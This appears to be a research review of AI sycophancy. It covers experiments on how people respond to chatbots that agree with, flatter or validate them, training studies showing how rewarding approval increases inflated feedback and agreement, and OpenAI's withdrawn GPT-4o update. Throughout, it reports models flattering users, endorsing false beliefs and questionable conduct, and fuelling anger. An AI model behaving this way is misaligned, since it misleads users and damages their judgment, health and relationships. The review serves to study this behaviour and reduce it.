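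Other studies ask the users themselves but combine agreement with validation or flattery. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with a chatbot or got feedback on their own writing, but the sycophantic versions of the chatbot offered both agreement and validation. Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured agreeableness and flattery separately but raised both with a single prompt. It also mentions an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust. That experiment comes closer to separating the two, but it used live conversation instead of a choice between fixed replies.

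Having authors and outsiders judge identical pairs would also show the effect of the rater's role more clearly than the datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared, which differed in many other ways. If flattery is as strong as in the table, about 80 independent comparisons from each group should usually be enough to detect it. If authors choose the response with praise only 56% of the time and outsiders 50%, the experiment would need about 1,100 from each.

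## Experiments with people talking to chatbots

In most of the experiments below, people talk to a chatbot about their own opinions, quarrels or writing and then rate it. The person who judges a compliment is therefore usually the person who received it, unlike in the experiments with fixed response pairs. But conversations are harder to control than written pairs. Researchers usually set the chatbot's behaviour with a *system prompt* (hidden standing instructions), and an instruction to be supportive can produce agreement, compliments and sympathy at once.

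### Supplying facts or only validating

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations, with 3,285 participants in all. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the ordinary chatbot, another with a version told to affirm their views, and a third with a version told to question them. A fourth group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the design to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

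Participants consistently preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and chose to talk to them. Talking to one made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to a chatbot that disagreed made them less so.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three different models, is the most useful for separating preferences. The researchers divided the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. For example, a supporter of gun control might hear evidence that it saves lives, or only that his concern makes a lot of sense. The one-sided facts caused the changes in extremity and certainty, and validation caused the enjoyment.

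This resembles the split Swann and colleagues found between judging feedback accurate and enjoying it. If people only wanted support for their beliefs, they should enjoy favourable evidence at least as much as bare approval. They enjoyed it less, which suggests that some of the weight $m$ on agreement comes from implied approval. Although the experiment separates evidence from affirmation, it doesn't separate agreement from comfort, because a chatbot that calls your view of abortion reasonable has still agreed with you.

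Participants also saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased. Belief-matching predicts this directly, because people who think their view is correct will think a chatbot that shares it is fair. Flattery predicts it only if a pleasant conversation makes people more lenient about bias. A rater who has to pick the more honest reply could therefore favour agreement without caring about praise.

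After talking to an agreeing chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This suggests that some people hear agreement as a compliment to their judgment, though the chatbots may also have complimented them directly.

*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) uses a different method to separate facts from tone. Participants learned about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of choosing one. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the policy, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant of the information strongly affected people's attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. Many participants probably had no firm opinion for the information to match, since the policy is not widely known. The results support the finding by Rathje and colleagues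 that persuasion comes mostly from facts, but they don't show what people enjoyed.

Agreeable chatbots don't always strengthen people's existing leanings. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, an ordinary chatbot tended to move people away from their initial leanings, and a more sycophantic version had no clear effect in either direction. A chatbot's influence on people is therefore a poor measure of how much they like it.

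### When compliments make agreement look false

The experiment in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun and Wang, 2025) comes closest to varying agreement and praise independently. Sun and Wang had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for about six minutes each. They chose the topic because opinion was fairly evenly divided in a pretest, with 45% of people positive and 40% negative.

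The chatbot began with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. It then either adapted its stance to match that opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its manner was either complimentary or neutral. All four versions drew on the same information. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales afterwards.

Agreement and compliments had different benefits. The adapting chatbot produced less *reactance*, the irritation and fault-finding that people show when they feel someone is pushing them (2.09 against 2.75). The complimentary chatbot gave people a stronger sense of human contact (4.10 against 3.56). But the two didn't combine well when participants judged how authentic the chatbot seemed:

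| Manner | Presents both sides | Adapts to the user's stance |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |

Agreement raised authenticity by 0.38 points when the chatbot was neutral and lowered it by 0.48 when it was complimentary. The split score from the theory section can't produce this pattern, because it adds the effects of agreement and praise together. It needs another term:

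$$s = q + m\,b + p\,f + c\,bf$$

For these authenticity ratings, $m$ is 0.38, $p$ is 0.32 and $c$ is −0.86. Here people discounted compliments from a chatbot that agreed with them, whereas the theory section suggested they might discount compliments from someone who contradicts them.

The participants' comments suggest why. Twenty-six of those who used the complimentary, agreeing version expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man". But a man who used the neutral, agreeing version thought it agreed because he was making good points. Condon's students also trusted the sincerity of agreement more than that of praise.

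The authenticity questions asked whether the chatbot seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please. They therefore measured whether people noticed sycophancy more than whether they disliked it, and a person could find a chatbot a bit fake and still like it. Sun and Wang's evidence that the combination also reduced trust comes from a mediation analysis, which has the same difficulty establishing cause and effect as Condon's partial correlations. In a separate mediation analysis, though, compliments increased trust and the intention to keep using the chatbot by making it feel more human.

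The compliments also mixed praise with agreement. The instructions for the complimentary versions suggested phrases such as "You're absolutely right!", so even the balanced one may have sounded as if it agreed. The neutral versions were more formal, and participants found them only slightly less complimentary than the others (4.81 against 4.97). The interaction was close to the conventional threshold for significance ($p = 0.033$), and a replication with stronger compliments that don't express agreement would be worthwhile.

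Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found a similar pattern with a graded scale. About 1,000 people read accounts of conflicts at work or in private life, each with a chatbot reply that was critical, neutral, politely supportive, strongly approving or effusive. As validation increased, trust and perceived competence first rose and then fell. Praise began at the fourth level and became flattery at the fifth, but agreement also increased, so we can't tell which of them put people off. The conflicts were also written by the researchers, and people may tolerate effusive praise more when it is about themselves.

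### Endorsing what someone did

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered experiments on personal quarrels, with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four situations adapted from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum readers had judged the original posters to be in the wrong, and participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's conduct or sided with the forum. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers had instructed the critical model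 to stay polite, so rudeness is unlikely to explain the results.

The table gives the effect of endorsement on each outcome, in points on a seven-point scale:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, style varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, source varied (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
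| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People clearly preferred endorsement, but we can't tell which preference was responsible. "You were right to leave" agrees with someone who believes she was right, and it also reassures her that her reaction was justified. Most people describing their own quarrel probably think they behaved fairly well, so belief-matching and emotional validation both favour the endorsing reply.

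One of the researchers' examples does separate belief-matching from validation. A user writes, "I think I did something wrong," and the chatbot replies, "You did what's right for you." This reassures the user but contradicts her belief, so she is in the same position as the doubtful essay writer. Experimenters could estimate $v$ and $m$ separately, as with confident and doubtful writers, by asking people before the chat whether they believe they behaved well.

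Undetected error may also have contributed. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and a user may not notice this omission because she has told the story from her own side. Participants often described the endorsing chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

#### Warm and neutral style

In the first of the imagined-conflict experiments, Cheng and colleagues independently varied whether replies endorsed the user and what style they were written in. Half the replies were warm and human-like, with emotion, informality and a sense of personal connection, and half were neutral and machine-like. Style had no detectable effect on how right people felt, how willing they were to repair the relationship, how good they thought the reply was or whether they would return. A preference for a friendly tone therefore can't explain the preference for endorsement.

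The exception was trust in the chatbot's integrity, which endorsement raised by 0.57 points less when the reply was warm. If the researchers used the neutral style as the reference condition, as is usual, endorsement raised this kind of trust by 0.61 points in neutral replies and 0.04 in warm ones. The confidence interval for the 0.57-point difference runs from almost zero to 1.14, so its size is very uncertain. But the direction agrees with Sun and Wang's finding that a warm, complimentary manner makes agreement look less sincere.

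These results don't rule out a preference for flattery or emotional validation, because a warm reply may contain no compliment and a neutral one can still tell the user that her anger was justified. With only about 200 people in each of its four groups, the experiment could also have missed an effect of style on rated quality of up to about a third of a point, judging by the precision of its other estimates.

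The other imagined-conflict experiment used only the neutral replies and told some participants that a person had written them. These participants rated the replies 0.64 points higher for quality and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points more than participants who thought a machine had written them. But endorsement made both groups feel about equally justified. If endorsement persuades people by making them feel liked, we might expect it to work better when they think it comes from a person, who can like them.

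### Affirmation compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their results may reflect participants' dislike of being criticised more than their enjoyment of being endorsed. The researchers had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as tacit approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) created a neutral chatbot to compare with an affirming one. Their five preregistered studies involved 3,075 people, most of whom discussed personal situations with versions of GPT-4o. The affirming chatbot agreed with and supported the user's views. The neutral chatbot wrote a reply with no instructions about what stance to take, and a second pass removed any remaining validation. Both had the same instructions on tone, formatting and conversational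 style.

In one study, 391 people rated how much of four kinds of support they had received. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. The affirming chatbot led by 0.73 on esteem support (validation and recognition of strengths), by 0.54 on understanding and care, and by 0.39 on certainty. Its lead on information (practical advice and new perspectives) was 0.07, too small to distinguish from chance.

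If people like affirmation because they think it is accurate, we might expect them to rate it as more informative too. They didn't, which suggests that they valued it for the comfort. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a chatbot that agrees with someone will offer fewer new perspectives. People may have found its advice sounder but less new, which would leave the overall rating for informativeness about the same.

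People did not tire of affirmation, at least over three weeks. In the longest study, 1,364 people were assigned either to no chatbot or to 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging one. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those with the affirming one felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster. They also consistently rated the conversations as more helpful. Unlike Rathje and colleagues, the researchers found no sign that people came to rate themselves further above average. This may be because people are more likely to take agreement as a sign of their intelligence when the subject is politics than when it is whether to end a friendship.

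The last study came closest to collecting preference labels. Five hundred people had short conversations with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 273 people (54.6%). The published test statistic implies that the other two were chosen by 125 and 102, but not which was more popular. If having a third option didn't affect how people chose between the other two, people would choose the affirming chatbot over the more popular alternative about 69% of the time, and over the less popular one about 73% of the time. On the scale of the split score, that is a lead of 0.8 to 1.0, several times the weight of about 0.24 on agreement in the audit by Sharma and colleagues.

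People who picked the affirming chatbot were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objectivity. These reasons fit emotional validation better than belief-matching, although people may feel understood by someone who agrees with them.

Chatbots that affirm people's opinions don't always earn more trust than neutral ones. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a chatbot that gave balanced views, 5.17 for one that reinforced the participant's opinion and 4.56 for one that opposed it. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than each of the others. One participant thought it unreliable because it had adopted her opinion as soon as she questioned it. A chatbot's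 agreement can become worthless to someone who sees it change its mind so easily, although belief-matching predicts that she would welcome the change.

Naveed and Fain compared an ordinary chatbot with an objective one and two sycophantic ones, one more extreme than the other. People found the objective chatbot less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But neither sycophantic chatbot scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, even though the more extreme one was told to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The ordinary chatbot may already have been agreeable enough. On one test of whether models adopt a user's stated opinions, it agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective chatbot and 89.5% for the most sycophantic.

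If people stop rewarding extra agreement beyond some point, ratings alone shouldn't push a model to constant agreement. However, Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per chatbot in each of their two tasks. Comparisons between groups of that size reliably detect only differences above about half a standard deviation, and most of the effects involving quality or trust in the larger experiments are smaller than that.

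### Which outcome resembles a preference label?

Raters usually produce preference labels by choosing between replies, but most of these experiments asked each person to rate a single chatbot. We can compare the outcomes by converting each effect into the chance that a randomly chosen person who used the affirming chatbot gave a higher rating than one who used the alternative. The figures from Cheng and colleagues are rough because they rely on standard deviations estimated from the published confidence intervals.

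| Outcome | Experiment | Effect in standard deviations | Chance of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation and recognition of strengths | Ibrahim and colleagues, against neutral | 0.73 | 70% |
| Understanding and care | Ibrahim and colleagues, against neutral | 0.54 | 65% |
| Rated quality | Cheng and colleagues, own conflict, against disapproval | 0.33 | 59% |
| Intention to return | Cheng and colleagues, own conflict, against disapproval | 0.31 | 59% |
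| Trust in competence | Cheng and colleagues, own conflict, against disapproval | 0.31 | 59% |
| Trust in integrity | Cheng and colleagues, own conflict, against disapproval | 0.27 | 58% |
| Advice and new perspectives | Ibrahim and colleagues, against neutral | 0.07 | 52% |

The two largest effects come from questions about whether the chatbot was validating and caring, which is close to what the researchers had told it to be. People can notice validation without rewarding it, so these effects do not necessarily reflect the strongest preferences.

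Rated quality is probably the best stand-in for the labels of paid raters, since Anthropic asked its raters to pick the more helpful and honest reply. The more agreeable response also won 59% of untied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the same figure as in the table. The match is partly luck, because the ratings of the two chatbots came from different people, and differences in how generously people rate can obscure a preference. If each participant had compared both chatbots directly, the preference would probably have looked stronger, as it did when Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose.

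Enjoyment is more like a customer's thumbs-up, which is given after a conversation and without instructions. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, enjoyment also depended most clearly on validation. Intention to return has more to do with engagement, and a person may come back for company without thinking the last answer was particularly good. The choice in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues has the right form for a label, but asking which chatbot people want to keep talking to may favour pleasant company over good advice.

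Trust is the least dependable proxy, because the effect of agreement on trust depends on the subject. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), 100 people worked on a task with a chatbot's help. Those whose chatbot went along with factual errors trusted it only 58% of the time, as measured by their actions, and reported trusting it less by the end. Trust rose in the group with an ordinary chatbot. Participants may have noticed the errors, which is easier to do with facts than with one person's account of a quarrel.

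These outcomes can also respond differently to the same information. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a chatbot that endorsed their conduct. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations and the intention to return by 0.15. A longer warning, which added that such behaviour harms relationships and well-being, also lowered rated quality by 0.14. Neither warning detectably changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, or how right they thought they had been.

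People in Fogg and Nass's experiment likewise enjoyed compliments that they knew were meaningless. The evidence from the warnings is weaker, because failing to detect an effect on how understood people felt doesn't show that there was none. But if the pattern holds, a paid rater watching for sycophancy may mark it down while customers still enjoy it. Training on raters' choices of the better answer would then teach a model mainly to match beliefs, while training on thumbs-up ratings would also teach it to validate feelings. Researchers could test this by separately asking users which of two replies is the better answer and which they enjoyed more.

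## Training experiments: what optimizing for approval changes

A rater preference affects users only if training passes it on to the model. The most direct test is to optimize a model for some kind of approval and measure which forms of sycophancy increase. If the earlier predictions are right, rewarding agreement should increase opinion conformity and mimicry, and rewarding praise should increase inflated feedback.

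### Reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling

Sharma and colleagues measured inflated feedback, opinion conformity and mimicry during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2 in 2023. Inflated feedback and mimicry increased as training went on. The researchers also studied a 52-billion-parameter assistant trained only for helpfulness, against a different preference model. In that assistant, inflated feedback and opinion conformity increased, and mimicry showed no clear trend.

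Another experiment used best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's preference model. For each prompt, a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful wrote 32 responses, and the preference model chose the best of the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. Choosing from more responses reduced opinion conformity and mimicry.

| Form | Reinforcement learning, Claude 2 | Reinforcement learning, 52-billion-parameter assistant | Best-of-N, Claude 2's preference model |
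|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated feedback | Rose | Rose | No fall reported |
| Opinion conformity | No rise reported | Rose | Fell |
| Mimicry | Rose | No clear trend | Fell |

Inflated feedback is the only form that rose in both training runs. Sharma and colleagues didn't track capitulation or emotional validation in these experiments.

The same preference model increased mimicry in reinforcement learning and reduced it in best-of-32 sampling. The two procedures started from different language models and used different prompts, which may be enough to explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that best-of-32 sampling can make any response at most 32 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning can keep strengthening a behavior that starts out rare. The reductions fit what Shapira and colleagues found with other preference models, where best-of-N sampling made responses less sycophantic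 on most prompts.

Sharma and colleagues then put a request before each conversation, asking the assistant to be honest and ignore the user's opinions or mistakes. With this request, the preference model consistently chose less sycophantic responses. It could evidently distinguish sycophantic responses from honest ones, but gave honesty less weight when the prompt didn't ask for it. This weighting could have come from raters who enjoyed agreement or from raters who missed the errors.

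### Flattery, or agreement where it costs less

The increases in inflated feedback are consistent with a preference for flattery. Both preference models learned partly from HH-RLHF, whose raters could receive compliments. Opinion conformity and mimicry, which a preference for belief-matching would directly predict, each rose in only one run. If belief-matching were the only preference involved, we might expect all three forms of sycophancy to rise together.

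But agreeing with the user sacrifices more accuracy in some tasks than in others. Suppose that agreement adds $m = 0.6$ to the score raters give a reply, a factual error subtracts 0.8, and praise has no effect. A reply that repeats a user's factual mistake then scores 0.2 lower than one that corrects it. A review that shares the user's opinion of a poem scores 0.6 higher than one that disagrees, because neither verdict is plainly wrong. If both kinds of agreement start at 50%, training to the optimum with $\beta = 1$ reduces factual agreement to 45% and raises agreeable feedback to 65%. Training can therefore make a model inflate its feedback more often, while also correcting more factual mistakes, even if raters don't value praise.

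This would also explain why best-of-N sampling reduced opinion conformity and mimicry. It explains the rise in mimicry during Claude 2's training less well, unless raters often failed to notice mistakes of that kind. Praising the 300 arguments in the feedback tests also sacrificed some accuracy, because GPT-3.5 had written them to contain logical errors, so the feedback was not entirely a matter of taste.

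The measure of inflated feedback also mixes the two preferences. Sharma and colleagues added one of four phrases to each request for comments, and GPT-4 judged whether the feedback was more positive than feedback on the same text without the phrase. They then subtracted the result for the two phrases that distance the user from the text from the result for the two that suggest he likes it. The table shows how much each preference favours a positive review over a negative one, assuming as before that 80% of authors think well of their own work:

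| Added phrase | Lead from belief-matching | Lead from flattery |
|---|---|---|
| "I really like" the text | $m$ | 0 |
| "I wrote" the text | $0.6m$ | $p$ |
| "I really dislike" the text | $-m$ | 0 |
| "I did not write" the text | 0 | 0 |

The average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two is $1.3m + 0.5p$, so the measure is more than twice as sensitive to belief-matching as to flattery. Raters with $m = 0.6$ and no interest in praise would raise it by more (0.78) than raters with $p = 0.9$ and no interest in agreement (0.45).

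To help distinguish belief-matching from flattery, researchers could plot feedback over the course of training separately for users who say they like a text and users who say they wrote it. If raters reward only belief-matching, feedback should become more positive for users who like the text than for those who wrote it, because some authors dislike their own work. If raters reward flattery instead, feedback should become more positive for users who wrote the text.

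### Sycophancy before reinforcement learning

Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues infer that earlier stages of training contributed. Yang and colleagues later argued the same from their copies of open models. Perez, Ringer and colleagues had studied the 52-billion-parameter assistant in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using multiple-choice questions from users who introduced themselves as holding a particular view. Models trained with RLHF tended to side with the user. The researchers suspected that flaws in human preferences were responsible for this opinion conformity, but a finished model's answers can't show which stage of training produced them.

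Sharma and colleagues add that if the preference model had strongly penalised sycophancy, reinforcement learning would have removed it. That is probably right, but a preference model that neither rewarded nor penalised sycophancy would also have left it in place. Only an increase in a behaviour during training is evidence that the preference model rewards it.

The starting level also limits how much a behaviour can increase. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 0.6 raises a behaviour from 50% of responses to 65%, but from 95% to only 97%. If a model already agrees with nearly everybody before reinforcement learning, its raters could have a considerable preference for agreement that hardly shows in its training curve, so we can't rank rater preferences by how much each form of sycophancy rose.

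### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward signal in an update it soon withdrew. Those users were rating praise and comfort directed at them, so flattery and emotional validation should affect these ratings most.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April. By 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

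*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the longer of OpenAI's two accounts, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. The update included the thumbs ratings, fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI believes that its primary reward signal had been limiting sycophancy until these changes together weakened that signal.

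A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let $r_0$ be the primary reward, $r_u$ the reward from users' ratings, and $w$ the share of the total weight that users' ratings receive:

$$r = (1-w)\,r_0 + w\,r_u$$

A modest change in the weights can determine whether training increases or reduces undeserved praise, even if what users like stays the same. Suppose that undeserved praise lowers the primary reward by 0.3 and raises users' ratings by 0.9. Its combined reward is then $1.2w - 0.3$, which is positive when $w$ exceeds 0.25. If half of the responses contain undeserved praise before training and $\beta = 0.25$, training to the optimum reduces that share to 44% with $w = 0.2$ and raises it to 56% with $w = 0.3$.

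#### What OpenAI knew and what it suspected

OpenAI observed the sycophantic behaviour directly and knew which changes it had made. It also knew that the users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the company's pre-release checks tested for sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of users' reactions.

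OpenAI is much less certain about the cause. It calls it an "early assessment" that each change "may have played a part", and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. In its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames short-term feedback more definitely. It also says there that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so the update may have given them more influence rather than introducing them. Neither post compares the update with an otherwise identical model trained without the new signal, which we would need to measure the signal's effect.

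The trial with users doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups should earn more of them whether or not its answers improve. It also looked at side-by-side preferences and usage, which are more independent, but these also measure what people like without showing why.

OpenAI thought that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Memory could plausibly do this without any change in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with and without a one-paragraph user profile before the message. A matching profile increased inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average.

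#### Which preferences fit the reported behaviour

OpenAI's first post calls the model "overly flattering or agreeable". Its later post lists validating doubts, fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions.

Flattery explains the compliments, but it doesn't explain well why the model reinforced negative emotions. When someone writes that he is a failure, a flatterer would tell him he isn't. Emotional validation predicts a reply that treats his despair as justified, and belief-matching predicts one that accepts his low opinion of himself. "Validating doubts" may be similar, although OpenAI doesn't say whether people were doubting themselves or something else, such as a doctor's advice. Either emotional validation or belief-matching could explain why the model encouraged anger at another person, as in the experiments on personal quarrels.

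The incident therefore suggests that optimizing for customers' approval reinforces other behaviors besides praise. It doesn't show whether the model also began endorsing more factual mistakes, because neither post reports measurements of that.

### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether training a model to sound warmer also makes it more willing to agree with false claims. They took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. The rewrites had more empathy, informality and validating language but were supposed to keep the same facts, and the researchers checked 50 of them against the originals. They then trained five models to imitate the warm replies: two versions of Llama, a Mistral model, a Qwen model and GPT-4o.

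The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, so it involved no preference model or reward. It still bears on how validation spreads, because the rewriting was meant to change the manner of each reply without making it agree with the user more.

The researchers tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, medical questions and conspiracy theories. In some versions of a question, the user also mentioned feeling sad, angry or happy, described a relationship with the model, or said how much the answer mattered. The user could also suggest a wrong answer, for example by saying he thinks the capital of France is London.

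On questions without any such additions, the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. Warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract mentions increases of 10 to 30 points, which is more than any of these averages. The gap between warm and original models also depended on what the user had added:

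| The user's message | Additional errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.4 |
| With any of the three emotions | 8.9 |
| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| With a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

#### How much of this is agreement?

Warm models gave more wrong answers even when the user had expressed no belief. In the same analysis, the gap was 11 points when the user had expressed a wrong belief and 6.8 points when the user had expressed neither a belief nor an emotion. Most of the 11-point gap therefore reflects a general loss of accuracy, and only about 4 points depend on the user's mistake.

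Even this difference may overstate how much warmth increased deference. In the researchers' main regression, warmth training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.53. Suppose an original model's error rate rises from 20% to 40% when the user states a wrong belief. Multiplying the odds by 1.53 in both cases adds 7.7 percentage points to the lower rate and 10.5 to the higher one. Much of the wider gap could therefore arise without warm models giving any special weight to what users believe.

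Ibrahim and colleagues report that models trained to be warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a wrong belief. They also found early signs that the warm models affirmed users too readily when giving personal advice.

#### Controls

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, with direct, concise and emotionally neutral replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the original models' rates to 13 below, and they made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions tested. The conversations and the training method therefore don't explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

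The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so they hadn't simply become less capable, although the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the main effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. A system prompt asking the original models to be warm also tended to make them less accurate, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

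The cold replies were more concise as well as less warm, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of validating language. Testing a version with humour and informality but no validation would show whether friendliness alone has the same effect. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at changing tone without affecting accuracy.

#### Why comfort might spread to facts

Messages expressing sadness widened the accuracy gap significantly, while those expressing anger, happiness or closeness did not. If warmth training had taught the models to please people in general, we might expect the other messages to widen the gap too. Sadness calls for comfort more than the others do, so the result fits emotional validation better than flattery. But a sad remark attached to a factual question contains no mistaken belief for the model to endorse, so some of the extra errors must have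 another cause. Perhaps the models had learned that comforting answers seldom contain unwelcome facts.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models learned to connect warmth with agreement from people. We often soften the truth or avoid contradicting someone to be kind, so the two tend to occur together in ordinary writing. A model that learns to write more warmly may also learn to soften the truth and avoid contradicting the user.

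Reinforcement learning could also connect the two if responses that affirm feelings tend to express agreement as well. Rewarding the affirmation of feelings would then increase agreement, just as rewarding agreement increased praise in the theory section's example.

The warm models show that training a model to be comforting can also affect its factual answers, even when the training examples are meant to keep the facts unchanged. A reward for comfort might have a larger effect, since it would also favour agreeable responses that happen to be comforting. A strong separate reward for accuracy could prevent that. A model's agreement with false claims therefore doesn't prove that its raters wanted agreement.

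### Judges that reward supportive values

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a reward from an LLM judge instead of human raters. They wanted to know whether prompting the judge to favour an attractive value, such as empathy or courtesy, would train a model to agree when it shouldn't.

The researchers began with 3,602 names of values drawn from a study of real conversations with a chatbot. A language model scored each value for how likely it was to encourage sycophancy. For the 200 highest-scoring values, the model then predicted whether a judge who cared strongly about the value would prefer a sycophantic or an appropriate response in 20 test cases. From the top 50, the researchers picked 20 that covered different kinds of value. They chose these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, so the results don't show how often sycophancy arises by accident.

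Each value had two sets of grading instructions, or *rubrics*. One emphasized the value and the other suppressed it in favour of its opposite. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on each rubric. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, the judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. After 1,000 steps, a different judge that didn't see the rubrics evaluated each model's replies to more than 3,000 messages written to provoke inappropriate agreement.

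Models trained on the emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases on average, and models trained on the suppressed ones in 36.93%. Training with a judge that favoured no particular value gave a rate of 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the 2.95-point gap came from rewarding the values and the rest from suppressing them. The gap grew from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500. At the end of training, it was positive for all 20 values.

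When the researchers repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, emphasizing some, such as "self-expression," increased inappropriate agreement, while emphasizing others, such as "realistic expectations," reduced it. The effect depends on whether a rubric rewards agreement, so optimizing for a value doesn't by itself make a model sycophantic.

#### Emotional validation in the chosen values

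The language model that screened the values linked 86% of the top 50 to emotional validation and 52% to opinion matching, and a value could have more than one label. These figures are predictions made before any training, so they don't establish that emotional validation does more than opinion matching to make models sycophantic.

Across all 3,602 values, the screening model also linked more to emotional validation (50.6%) than to opinion matching (30.5%). Selecting the 50 values most likely to encourage sycophancy multiplied both shares by about 1.7, so the 86% for emotional validation mostly reflects how many human values have something to do with feelings.

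The rubrics don't separate the preferences either. The "supportiveness" rubric, which had the largest gap at 5.98 points, rewarded agreement by favouring responses that "validate their views". The "social harmony" rubric, with a gap of 3.97 points, favoured avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. Because these rubrics reward agreement directly, we can learn little about comfort from increased agreement in the trained model.

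The "empathy" rubric comes closest to a pure reward for emotional validation. It favoured responses that validated the user's feelings and showed understanding of his emotional state, although it also penalised those that ignored his perspective. The model trained to emphasise empathy agreed inappropriately more often than the one trained to suppress it. But the model trained to suppress empathy, whose judge put factual accuracy first, still did so more often than the model trained with the neutral judge. With one training run per rubric and about 3,300 test messages, a gap of a point or two for a single value could easily be due to chance.

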